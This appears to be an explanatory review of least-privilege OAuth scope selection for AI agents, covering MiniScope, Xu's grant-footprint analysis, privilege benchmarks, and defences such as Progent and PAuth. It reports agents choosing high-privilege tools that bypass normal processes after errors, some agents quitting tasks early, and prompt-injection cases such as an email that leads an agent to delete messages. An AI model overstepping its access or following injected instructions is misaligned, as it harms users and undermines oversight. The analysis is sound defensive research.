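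The solver needs a table showing which scopes allow each method. MiniScope takes this from the service's public documentation, so nobody has to write a permission function. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. One scope is broader than another if it allows all of the other's methods and at least one more. Each scope's parent is the broader scope that allows the fewest methods.

In services with flat hierarchies, such as Dropbox, each method has only one scope, so the choice is easy. Google Calendar has 17 scopes in a single tree five levels high, and 24 of its 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch.

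When there are several branches to choose from, requesting the narrowest scope for each call may not be enough. Suppose a plan needs methods m1 and m2, and the service offers three scopes.

| Scope | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| a | m1, x |
| b | m2, y |
| c | m1, m2, z |

Suppose a plan calls two API methods, m1 and m2. The narrowest scope for m1 is a, and the narrowest for m2 is b. Together, these scopes allow four methods (m1, m2, x and y). Scope c also supports the plan and allows only three methods, but an algorithm that chooses scopes one call at a time never selects it, because c isn't the narrowest scope for either call.

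### The integer program

MiniScope therefore compares whole sets of scopes. It uses an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that asks for the whole-number values that make a total as small as possible while meeting certain constraints. Each scope v has a variable xᵥ, which is 1 if MiniScope selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is:

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, summed over all scopes v

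The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. For each call i in the plan, Sᵢ is the set of scopes that the service accepts for that call. The constraint for each call is:

Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, summed over every scope v for which v itself or a scope below it is in Sᵢ

Each call needs at least one selected scope that allows it. In the example above, a and b have a weight of 4 and c has a weight of 3, so the solver selects c.

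The plan for the June calendar task has two calls, one to check availability and one to add the event, and each call adds a constraint. The full calendar scope would satisfy both constraints. But it is at the top of the tree and allows the most methods, so the solver will select a pair of scopes instead if the pair allows fewer methods in total. Whichever scopes it selects will cover every date, not just those in June.

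The hierarchy does not change the answer. A scope above one in Sᵢ allows every method the lower scope allows, including the call in question, so the service's table already lists it in Sᵢ. The solver could work from the table alone. The hierarchy would matter only if it contained information missing from the table, which is possible if a service published its own hierarchy. Zhu and colleagues leave that option open.

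When a later task needs more access, MiniScope sets the variables for already-granted scopes to 1 and solves the problem again. The user has to approve only the new scopes.

### Methods that the cost counts twice

Adding up method counts gives the right total only when the selected scopes don't overlap. Suppose a plan again needs m1 and m2, but the service offers scopes d = {m1, p, q}, e = {m2, p, q} and f = {m1, m2, r, s, t}.

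| Selection | Cost | Methods allowed |
|---|---|---|
| d and e | 3 + 3 = 6 | four: m1, m2, p, q |
| f | 5 | five: m1, m2, r, s, t |

The solver counts p and q twice when it totals d and e, which makes that total too high. It therefore selects f, even though f gives the agent one more method than d and e together would.

Overlap with scopes the agent already has causes the same error. If the agent has e and its next task needs m1, adding d would give it only one new method, m1, because e already allows p and q. Adding a scope g = {m1, w} would give it two. The solver weights d at 3 and g at 2, so it selects g. An agent that keeps working in one service will collect scopes over time, so this could happen often where scopes overlap.

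Xu avoids the problem by measuring a grant's footprint, the union of the operations its scopes allow, so that each operation counts once. MiniScope could do the same and still use an integer program. Each method m would have a variable yₘ, either 0 or 1, with the constraint yₘ ≥ xᵥ for every scope v that allows m. The program would then minimise the sum of the yₘ. In the first example, the sum would be 4 for d and e together and 5 for f, so the solver would correctly select d and e.

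Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the cost model, but a different cost for each scope couldn't fix this problem in general, because the overlap depends on which other scopes the solver selects. They don't report how often the problem changes the result in real services.

Even a correct count weights all methods equally, so listing calendars adds as much to the total as permanently deleting one. A developer could give deletion a higher weight, but would have to decide how many harmless methods equal one deletion. A single total can also hide that each of two sufficient grants allows something the other does not.

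### Scopes that cover only certain calendars

Counting the methods a scope allows also doesn't account for the resources those methods can reach. Google has one scope for events on every calendar the user can access and another for events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope ranks the second as broader because it allows every method of the first and some additional ones for owners, even though it excludes calendars that colleagues have shared with the user.

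If either scope would support a plan, the solver selects the one that reaches more calendars. A user who wanted to add an event to her own calendar could end up letting the agent delete events from a colleague's calendar that she has permission to edit. The scope for owned calendars would be safer for this task, even though it permits more methods.

The read-only scopes have the same problem. One covers events on public calendars and another covers events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope ranks both above the general read-only scope and treats them as equivalent because they allow exactly the same methods, although only the second gives access to the user's private appointments. If a plan needed a method missing from the general scope and MiniScope requested the scope for public calendars, the plan would satisfy the solver's constraint but fail on a private calendar.

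Zhu and colleagues noticed the reversed order and concluded that scope names don't reliably reflect what the scopes allow. This is true of the methods they allow, but here the names also indicate which resources the scopes reach, and the method table leaves that out. A better rule would treat one scope as narrower than another only if it allowed no additional methods and reached no additional resources. Under that rule, neither of the two scopes for editing events would be narrower than the other. But someone would first have to add the resources to the table, which brings back some of the work MiniScope was meant to avoid.

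### Comparing the solver with language models

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. The services' APIs ranged in size from 32 methods (Notion) to 247 (Slack). A language model wrote about 2,600 requests and listed the methods each one needed. Some requests needed a single method, while others needed several methods or several services. The requests cover most of each service's methods, but they may not resemble what users actually ask for.

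For comparison, five language models received the same plans and the table of methods and scopes, and tried to choose the narrowest sufficient scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's result on 70–83% of requests. The open models Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B matched it on only 20–34%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

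The models did best on services with flat hierarchies and worse on Google's deeper ones. They also had more trouble with requests that involved several services. On those, GPT-5's scopes allowed 12% more methods than MiniScope's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many. MiniScope's scopes allowed an average of around 30 methods across the whole test, so 12% is three or four extra methods.

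The models sometimes requested too little access, especially for Outlook. Zhu and colleagues blame Outlook's scope names, because `Mail.ReadWrite` sounds as if it includes everything in `Mail.Read` but doesn't.

The comparison favours the solver, because a model's answer counted as optimal only if its cost was as low as MiniScope's. The instructions told the models to prefer specific scopes and the least privilege, but didn't define privilege as the number of methods. The test would have marked a model as over-privileged for sensibly choosing the scope for owned calendars over the scope for all calendars, or for correctly choosing d and e over f. The instructions also told the models to output only a list of scopes, without reasoning.

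The results therefore show, unsurprisingly, that a solver is better at minimising method counts, but they are weaker evidence that models judge privilege badly. In a more recent test by Xu, six frontier models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Their task was easier because they chose from a list of grants instead of assembling one from a large table. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the earlier test came from searching the table, which ordinary software can do reliably.

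### Time and cost

The solver is also much faster than a language model. The following averages from Zhu and colleagues exclude the time users take to approve permissions. GPT-5 chose the scopes in the last column.

| Type of request | Agent without permission checks | With MiniScope | With a language model choosing scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service, one method | 2.92 s | 3.04 s | 6.49 s |
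| One service, several methods | 4.42 s | 4.54 s | 10.20 s |
| Several services | 4.91 s | 5.23 s | 20.50 s |

The paper's first version, from December 2025, gives MiniScope's added delay as 1–6% in some places and 1–7% in another. The averages in the table are 4.1%, 2.7% and 6.5%, so 1–7% is the accurate range. The user is unlikely to notice the added third of a second. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) cites a second version of the paper from October 2026, which may contain different figures.

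Choosing scopes with GPT-5 took far longer because the model had to read the specifications of every service involved. For requests that spanned several services, this added about 50,000 tokens and cost an estimated $0.063 each time. MiniScope's solver can run on the user's device at no extra charge.

### When the plan itself needs too much

MiniScope finds the narrowest scopes for the calls in a plan, but doesn't check whether the task needs those calls. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope's solver correctly determines that the new plan requires full access to Gmail, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve it.

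The attack fails if the user notices that replying to an email shouldn't require permission to delete messages. If the user had already given the agent full access for an earlier task and that permission was still in force, MiniScope would allow the deletion without prompting the user.

An agent can also choose an unnecessarily powerful method when nobody is attacking it. Parkinson and colleagues tested this with 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. Each scenario had six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. In one scenario, an agent had to change an employee's manager. Three of its tools used the normal personnel process, and the other three bypassed it, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each tool that used the normal process returned a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

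Across eight models, agents used a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones in an average of 27% of scenarios. If an agent using MiniScope planned to write directly to the database, the solver would look for the narrowest scopes that allowed direct writes, even though the personnel tool would have needed less access.

Parkinson and colleagues then added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. This reduced the average from 27% to 16%. In most of the models that improved, though, much of the reduction was a delay. The agent tried each standard tool once, received three errors and then used a high-privilege tool anyway.

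The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry tools at the same level first. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a high-privilege tool too early even without help, but it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each standard tool once and then reported that the task had failed.

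The labels must come from a source that an attacker can't change, and an agent can still ignore them. MiniScope could provide something similar by giving the agent a list of the calls that would require broader scopes before it chooses a plan. It could also accept several plans for the same task and select the one with the lowest permission score, but the scoring would have to avoid counting overlaps twice.

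## When no single grant is the smallest

Even when a solver counts every operation once, two grants can each allow something the other doesn't. In Xu's example from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and querying large datasets, an agent needs to read a project's metadata, and either of two scopes is enough.

| Scope | Methods allowed | Methods that change state | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
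| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

We can tell from the counts alone that neither scope contains the other. By subtraction, `bigquery` allows at least 83 state-changing methods that the read-only scope doesn't, and the read-only scope allows at least 362 reading methods that `bigquery` doesn't.

It is odd for a read-only scope to allow 61 methods that change state. Xu's scripts classify each method by its name and HTTP verb, so some of the 61 may be misclassified reads.

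Which scope is safer depends on what the user fears. Someone worried that a prompt injection could leak company data might prefer the scope that covers 10 services, while someone more worried about damaged tables might prefer the read-only one.

### Comparing grants by footprint

Xu treats a task T as a set of operations. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows, the footprint of a grant F is the union of these sets:

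A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

Three definitions follow from this:

- F is sufficient for the task if T ⊆ A(F).
- F is minimal if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F).
- F and G are incomparable if neither footprint contains the other.

Two minimal grants with different footprints are incomparable, because if one footprint contained the other, the larger grant wouldn't be minimal. A task therefore has a single smallest grant only if all its minimal grants have the same footprint.

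A minimal grant can be large. Both BigQuery scopes are minimal, including the one that allows 565 methods, because neither strictly contains another sufficient grant.

### How often the problem occurs

Microsoft advises developers to request the least privileged permissions their app needs. Xu generated tasks from the published tables for 517 Google APIs and for the 919 permissions of Microsoft Graph to find out how often a task has a single smallest grant.

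Most of the Google figures come from two kinds of task. A resource task contains all the methods for one kind of object, such as calendar events, if there are 2 to 25 such methods. A random task contains a few methods drawn from one API. For Graph, Xu grouped endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts and kept the groups with 2 to 12 endpoints. A program then listed every minimal grant for each task.

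| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, for programs acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, for programs acting on their own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, for programs acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two random methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| Google, five random methods | 8,340 | 3.4% |

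The figure for personal accounts comes from only 24 tasks, so it is less certain than the others. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes.

Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, a program could hold a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, the minimal grants range from 248 operations to 12,247. These are extreme cases. When Xu counted each distinct set of minimal grants once, the widest grant in a set typically allowed twice as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and 3.6 times as many on Graph with work accounts.

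These rates describe the vendors' tables, not the work agents do. The resource task for calendar events includes deleting and moving them, but the agent in the June example only had to add one. The random tasks gave similar rates, which suggests that the size of a task may not matter much, but real plans aren't random. Xu notes that there is no public record of agents' workloads that could show how often agents meet the problem.

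The generated tasks also stay within one API or one area of Graph. A task that uses several services with no shared scopes has a unique minimum only if its part in each service has one. Agents that work across many services could therefore encounter tasks without a unique minimum at higher rates than these.

The tables also omit which resources a method can reach. Including them could make comparable scopes incomparable, as with Google's two scopes for editing calendar events, but would never make incomparable scopes comparable. For a particular task, though, it could remove the choice between scopes. For example, the scope for owned calendars isn't sufficient if the agent has to edit a colleague's calendar.

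### Ranking grants with a number

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't settle the choice between two incomparable grants, because both have the same level. Xu compared grants by the highest level among their permissions and found ties in 67.4% of incomparable pairs for work accounts and 74.4% for programs acting on their own.

In one such pair, either permission lets a program list and create OAuth permission grants, which record what an app may access. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` reaches 355 endpoints, while `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` reaches 11. Both are level 4, which may be reasonable because either lets a program authorise other apps, but the level doesn't show that `Directory.ReadWrite.All` also allows hundreds of other operations.

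Most of these ties happen because the scale is coarse. Even when one sufficient grant contained the other, the two had the same level in about 61% of cases. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, comparable and incomparable pairs tied at almost the same rate. Microsoft also marks which permissions need an administrator's consent, which can separate some tied grants. Among the pairs for work accounts, 90 had the same level but differed in whether they needed that consent.

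A finer scale would leave fewer ties, but somebody would still have to decide what it measures. Xu compared grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change state, the number of services reached, and whether any operation is administrative. In 28.7% of incomparable pairs on Google, and in 15.7% to 23.4% in the two main Graph groups, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and larger on another. In the other pairs the measures don't conflict, so a careful person could often choose easily even though the grants are formally incomparable.

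If the measures are combined into a weighted total, the choice of weights determines which grant is smallest. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging agents for the access they hold, and suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The paper describes the resulting cost as defined by the organisation, not as an objective measure of privilege.

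Which of the two BigQuery scopes has the lower total depends on the weights. Suppose each reading method has a weight of 1 and each state-changing method has a weight of w, with no separate weight for administration. The totals are then 142 + 144w for `bigquery` and 504 + 61w for the read-only scope. With w = 3, `bigquery` has the lower total, at 574 against 687. With w = 5, the read-only scope does, at 809 against 862. The order changes at about w = 4.4, and Google's tables don't indicate whether one write is as dangerous as four reads or five.

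### Why finer permissions help and complicate

A vendor can always remove a choice between incomparable grants by adding a narrower scope. Suppose a task needs only method m1, and the available scopes are a = {m1, x, y} and b = {m1, z}, neither of which contains the other. If the vendor adds c = {m1}, then c is contained in both and becomes the only minimal grant. This works for any such pair because both grants include every method the task needs, so a scope with only the methods they share is also sufficient.

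But new scopes can also create a choice. If the vendor had started with a single scope {m1, x, y, z}, that scope would have been the unique minimum. Adding a and b would produce two incomparable minimal grants. Either grant would give the agent less access than the original scope, so a rise in incomparable choices isn't necessarily a bad sign.

The software vendor AdminDroid lists `AppRegistration.Create` among several new Microsoft Graph permissions that cover specific operations. A program that manages app registrations can combine it with `Directory.Read.All`, which gives access to 297 endpoints, 20 of which change state. The alternative, `Application.ReadWrite.All`, gives access to fewer endpoints, 243, but 153 of them change state.

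Developers and administrators must also find out when a new permission becomes available. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) suggests four ways to do this, including writing a script that lists the permissions Graph defines.

Some missing scopes aren't worth adding. Xu sorted incomparable pairs by how the two grants differ. In 27.8% to 46.0% of pairs, each grant reaches services that the other doesn't, so the missing scope would have to span parts of the catalogue that the vendor keeps apart. The BigQuery pair belongs to the rarest group, at 5.2% to 12.7%, in which one grant reaches more operations and the other changes more state. The remaining 41.3% to 66.9% typically pair a coarse permission for a narrow area with a fine permission for a wide one, and an intermediate scope is a realistic remedy for these.

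### Choosing scopes one call at a time

The Model Context Protocol recommends requesting scopes gradually, but an example in the last section showed that this can leave an agent with more access than the whole task needs. Xu tested how often this happens in Google's catalogue, using 23,448 synthetic workflows, each made up of two to eight methods from a single API.

A program that took the narrowest minimal grant at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even a program that deliberately took the widest minimal grant at each step ended with more than the smallest grant in only 5.5% of workflows. Requesting scopes gradually on Google's APIs therefore rarely leads to more than the smallest grant. Xu couldn't run the same test on Graph, whose table lacks the necessary structure, and the result may not hold for workflows that cross several services.

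### What models choose when asked for the least access

Xu had six frontier models choose grants for 285 Graph tasks, for a total of 1,708 decisions. Each time, the model saw the minimal grants mixed with larger ones that were also sufficient, and was instructed to choose the grant that added the least authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of decisions, but chose the minimal grant that allowed the fewest operations in only 74.1%.

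Some of the gap reflects defensible choices, such as accepting more operations to avoid writes. But in 22.1% of decisions, the model passed over an option that was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. Such a choice can still be minimal, because a grant that reaches 355 endpoints counts as minimal as long as the grant that reaches 11 includes one operation it lacks. A benchmark that scored only minimality would therefore miss these mistakes.

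In a second experiment, every option was minimal. Given only the permissions' names, the models chose the narrowest grant in 54.6% of 588 decisions. When Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed, this rose to 79.9%. The models improved unevenly, with three then choosing the narrowest grant almost every time and the other three choosing it in 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions.

### What agents choose when nobody asks

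Models do worse when they have a job to finish and nobody has mentioned least privilege. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as agents on ToolPrivBench, the source of the 544 scenarios in the last section's experiment with privilege labels. As in that experiment, an agent fails if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

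Six of the 11 agents failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest failure rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures usually came after a standard tool had returned its scripted temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues later confirmed that the errors mattered by switching them off for three small models. The failure rate dropped from 56.6% to 8.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.4% to 6.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but didn't change for Llama-3.1-8B.

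The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Parkinson and colleagues reran four of the six models that had exceeded 30%. Two stayed above that level, but DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 31.8% to 18.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. After its first error, Llama often called tools that didn't exist, which ended the scenario. The two teams also ran the models on different services and shuffled the tools differently.

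Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, the models' scores for harmful behaviour fell sharply, but one model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training for least privilege worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Parkinson and colleagues mention a follow-up, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), in which a small model benefited more from a least-privilege instruction after similar training.

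A second benchmark, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests skills, which are written guides that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and which actions are allowed. It arranges skills and tools for email, online shopping and file management into five privilege levels, which are hidden from the models. For example, to count a user's unread emails, an agent needs only `email-observe`, at the lowest level. It could also choose `email-manage`, which allows mass sending and permanent deletion, and whose description stresses convenience.

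The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests when choosing a skill, mostly by choosing one with too much privilege. Failure rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request's wording made the necessary access fairly explicit, and 75.3% to 87.3% when it suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

In the second part of the test, the models received a skill and had to choose tools for it. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests. This result is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if it included any tool outside the reference answer, even one at the same level. In the shopping requests, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between tools, which makes the right boundary hard to recognise. But some of the reference answers may be too strict, since ten different models almost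 never matched them.

| | Xu's mixed lists | ToolPrivBench | FORTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | a grant | a tool to do the job | a skill, or tools for a given skill |
| Told to prefer less privilege | yes | no | no |
| Errors along the way | none | first call to each standard tool | none |
| Order of the options | some are incomparable | standard tools rank below the others | five fixed levels |
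| Result | minimal in 99.0% of decisions, narrowest in 74.1% | 6 of 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios | 35.5–52.7% failed for skills, 45.2–66.6% for tools |

The results in the last row are therefore compatible. A model can identify a smaller grant when asked to compare several, yet choose a powerful tool when its first attempt at a task fails. Differences between the models tested may also explain some of the gap.

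Both benchmarks also avoid incomparable grants by design. The reviewers for ToolPrivBench discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, and Li and colleagues built FORTIS so that every request had one minimum. When two of them checked 200 requests, they disagreed on seven, mostly over whether one coarse tool or several fine ones gave less access. Xu points out that the same conflict between coarse and fine tools produces many of the incomparable grants in real catalogues.

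### Labels for tools and grants

Parkinson and colleagues' privilege labels made agents less likely to use a high-privilege tool too early. To check whether the content of the labels mattered, the researchers tried notes in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time. These notes didn't appreciably help any of the eight models, and they raised DeepSeek-v3.2's failure rate from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because the model less often gave up without calling a tool.

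The labels don't have to be precise. In a smaller test on 100 scenarios with two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege ratings with random numbers. This makes labelling easier, but it also suggests that an agent will follow a wrong label. The form of the label also mattered. For the larger model, labels that stated only whether a tool could read, write or administer had no effect, while ratings of low, medium or high cut failures from 55% to 32%.

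In the main experiment, the ratings perfectly separated the standard tools from the high-privilege ones in every scenario. A single rating can't separate incomparable grants this way. One BigQuery scope allows more writes and the other has wider reach, so giving either one the lower rating would hide what it grants beyond the other. Showing only the number of operations, as Xu did in the second experiment, would steer a model towards `bigquery`, which has 144 state-changing methods.

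Xu instead recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the BigQuery task, the approval screen could list both scopes, with the number of services each reaches and the number of state-changing methods each allows. The user could then choose based on whether a leak or a damaged table would be worse.

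## Limiting a permission to one task's resources and arguments

The narrowest scope a service offers can still allow far more than a task needs. If a user tells an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, an ordinary OAuth scope for transfers lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Several methods narrow this permission by writing more of the user's instruction into it.

### Scopes limited to chosen resources

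Some services let users choose which objects a scope covers. Google Drive's `drive.file` scope gives an app access only to the files that a user uses with that app. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive scopes if their apps only upload, download or delete specific files. GitHub lets users limit an access token to chosen repositories.

Microsoft Graph has "Selected" permissions for SharePoint, where organisations store shared files. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026), an administrator can use `Files.SelectedOperations.Selected` to give an app access to particular files or folders. Access to a folder includes every file in it, as in AC4A. Microsoft explains that a similar permission for list items also covers files, because SharePoint treats every file as a list item. An administrator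 who wants an app to access only files must therefore use the permission for files.

A bank that worked this way could let the user choose one account for the agent to pay from. The agent could still send everything in that account to anyone. If the bank also treated payees as resources, the user could choose Bob, and the agent could pay only him, but it could still send him any amount. The amount is harder to limit this way because it is an argument of the call, not an object the user can select beforehand.

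### Requests that contain the payment's details

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9396) defines a parameter, `authorization_details`, for putting such details into an OAuth request. The parameter contains one or more objects, each with a type that determines which other fields the object may have. The main example is a bank transfer, and the same fields could describe the payment to Bob.

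| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `type` | `payment_initiation` |
| `actions` | `initiate` |
| `instructedAmount` | 100 USD |
| `creditorName` | Bob |
| `creditorAccount` | Bob's account number |

The authorization server uses these details to ask for the user's consent, then issues a token tied to the approved details. When the agent tries to pay, the bank can compare the payment with those details and refuse to send 101 dollars, or to send 100 dollars to someone else. Whether the agent can pay Bob 100 dollars twice depends on the bank, because the standard leaves it to each API's designers to define what the fields mean.

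That freedom makes requests hard to compare. Permission to write might include permission to read in one API but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore provide no general way to tell whether one request is for more access than another. Each API needs its own comparison rule, just as each AC4A application needs its own function for subtracting permissions.

An agent that uses an unfamiliar bank also has to know which fields the bank expects. The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let clients look up descriptions of the authorization detail types. It also defines an error for requests with insufficient details, so that the client can correct them.

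The protection is weaker if an attacker already controls the agent, because the agent writes the permission request. The agent could ask to send 100 dollars to Eve, and the user would have to notice the wrong name on the consent screen.

### Rules on a tool's arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an enforcement point that limits a tool's arguments without any change to the bank. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. A rule for the payment could look like this:

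`allow transfer when { recipient == "Bob" and amount == 100 }`

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. It applies the first rule whose conditions match the arguments. If none matches, Progent blocks the call and normally returns an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Conditions in Progent can include comparisons, lists and text patterns as well as exact values. Progent would need one condition to set the 200-dollar limit, which AC4A can't express without an extra node.

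But the rule above doesn't limit the number of payments. The agent could send Bob 100 dollars ten times unless Progent changed the policy after the first transfer. Surapani and colleagues argue for making a separate authorization decision for each action, and they list limiting the cumulative effect of those actions among the main unsolved problems.

An organisation can also write a fixed policy that Progent checks before the task's own rules. Suppose a company wants to prevent payments above 500 dollars. If its policy forbids them, Progent still checks smaller payments against the task's rules, which can limit the recipient to Bob. If the policy instead allows payments of up to 500 dollars, Progent approves them without checking the task's rules, so the agent can send 499 dollars to Eve.

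Shi and colleagues' procedure prevents a task's rules from restoring a call that the fixed policy forbids. The task's rules can still allow a call that the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids, so the procedure doesn't guarantee Shi and colleagues' claim that adding a task's rules never allows a call the fixed policy wouldn't allow alone.

A language model writes the rules for each task and can propose changes along the way. Before Progent applies a change, a solver compares the calls allowed by the old and new policies. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when:

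A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent asks for approval for any other change. For example, replacing Bob with Eve makes the old and new policies incomparable, in the same sense as two grants, and needs approval because the new policy allows a call that the old one didn't.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks on both benchmarks.

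In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request to widen a policy, to imitate a careless user. The figures therefore measure the quality of the rules the model wrote, not the protection added by the approval step. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so attack rates may be quite different for current models.

In an outside assessment of Progent, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong when writing them by hand. Progent also doesn't address attacks on an agent's text output, or attacks that stay within the rules, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product over other valid choices.

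### Rules for tools and rules for resources

Sharma and Grossman criticise Progent's rules for being specific to each tool. They write that a permission in AC4A applies to a resource however the agent reaches it.

AgentDojo's bank has one tool for sending money and another for changing a scheduled payment. In Progent, a rule that lets the first tool pay only Bob doesn't affect the second, which needs its own rule. In AC4A, one permission for payments to Bob could cover both tools and any others the bank added later.

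When allowing calls, the difference is mostly effort, because Progent blocks any tool that has no matching rule. Prohibitions are riskier, because if a company forbids payments to Eve through one tool but forgets the other, a broad rule allowing the second tool could still let the agent pay her.

AC4A's advantage depends on whether the permission function can identify the payee each call affects. If a call to change a scheduled payment contains only the payment's identifier and a new amount, the function can't determine the payee, just as it can't determine a calendar event's date from the event's identifier alone. The Outlook demonstration also doesn't fully support the claim, because adding an event through the web page required different permissions from adding it through the API.

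Resource permissions are therefore most useful when many tools access the same data, as with files and calendars. For a bank transfer, much of the danger is in the amount, which Progent's rules can limit more easily than resource permissions can.

### Deriving the expected call from the task

How well Progent's rule for Bob works depends on how well the policy writer understands the task. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which each server works out for itself which calls a task implies. The system is called PAuth, short for "Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization". Reshabh Sharma, the paper's first author, also co-wrote the AC4A paper.

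PAuth treats the user's instruction as authorization for the calls needed to carry it out, and for no others. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it.
2. The agent sends the signed text to the servers involved, such as the user's bank.
3. A language model on each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
4. Ordinary software extracts from the program the calls that this server should expect, including how to calculate each argument and which conditions must hold.
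5. When the agent makes a call, the server compares it with what it expects. If they match, the server carries out the call. Otherwise, it asks the user about that specific call.

The specification from the fourth step is called a natural language (NL) slice. The name comes from program slicing, a technique for finding the parts of a program that affect a chosen variable or statement. A slice for a transfer leaves out any part of the task that doesn't affect the transfer, such as an email the agent should send afterwards.

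For the payment to Bob, the slice is a transfer of 100 dollars from the user's account to Bob's. If the agent tries to send 101 dollars, the bank asks the user whether they want to send that amount. That question is much easier to answer than a request for general permission to make transfers.

The server never runs the program from the third step. If the program breaks the restricted grammar, the model gets two more attempts, and if both fail, the server authorizes nothing. The model sees the task and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or web pages, so an instruction hidden in an email can't affect the translation.

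### Paying a quarter of a balance

In the Bob example, the user supplies the amount and the recipient. PAuth's main advantage appears when an amount depends on information from another server. Suppose the user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", and owes 400 dollars on a Citi credit card. Chase derives this slice:

`Chase.transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)`

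Chase can't look up the Citi balance, and it doesn't trust the agent to report it. PAuth therefore has Citi return the balance in an envelope, a data structure that contains the value, a record of how it was produced and Citi's digital signature. The agent can pass the envelope to Chase but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

When the agent requests the transfer, Chase checks the signature, takes the balance of 400 dollars from the envelope and divides it by four. It then compares the result, 100 dollars, and the recipient with the amount and recipient in the agent's call.

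| Agent's call to Chase | Chase's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars to Citi, with Citi's envelope | 400 ÷ 4 = 100, and the recipient matches | allowed |
| 101 dollars to Citi, with Citi's envelope | the amount should be 100 | Chase asks the user |
| 100 dollars to John, with Citi's envelope | the recipient should be Citi | Chase asks the user |
| 125 dollars to Citi, with an invented balance of 500 | Citi's signature is missing or invalid | rejected |

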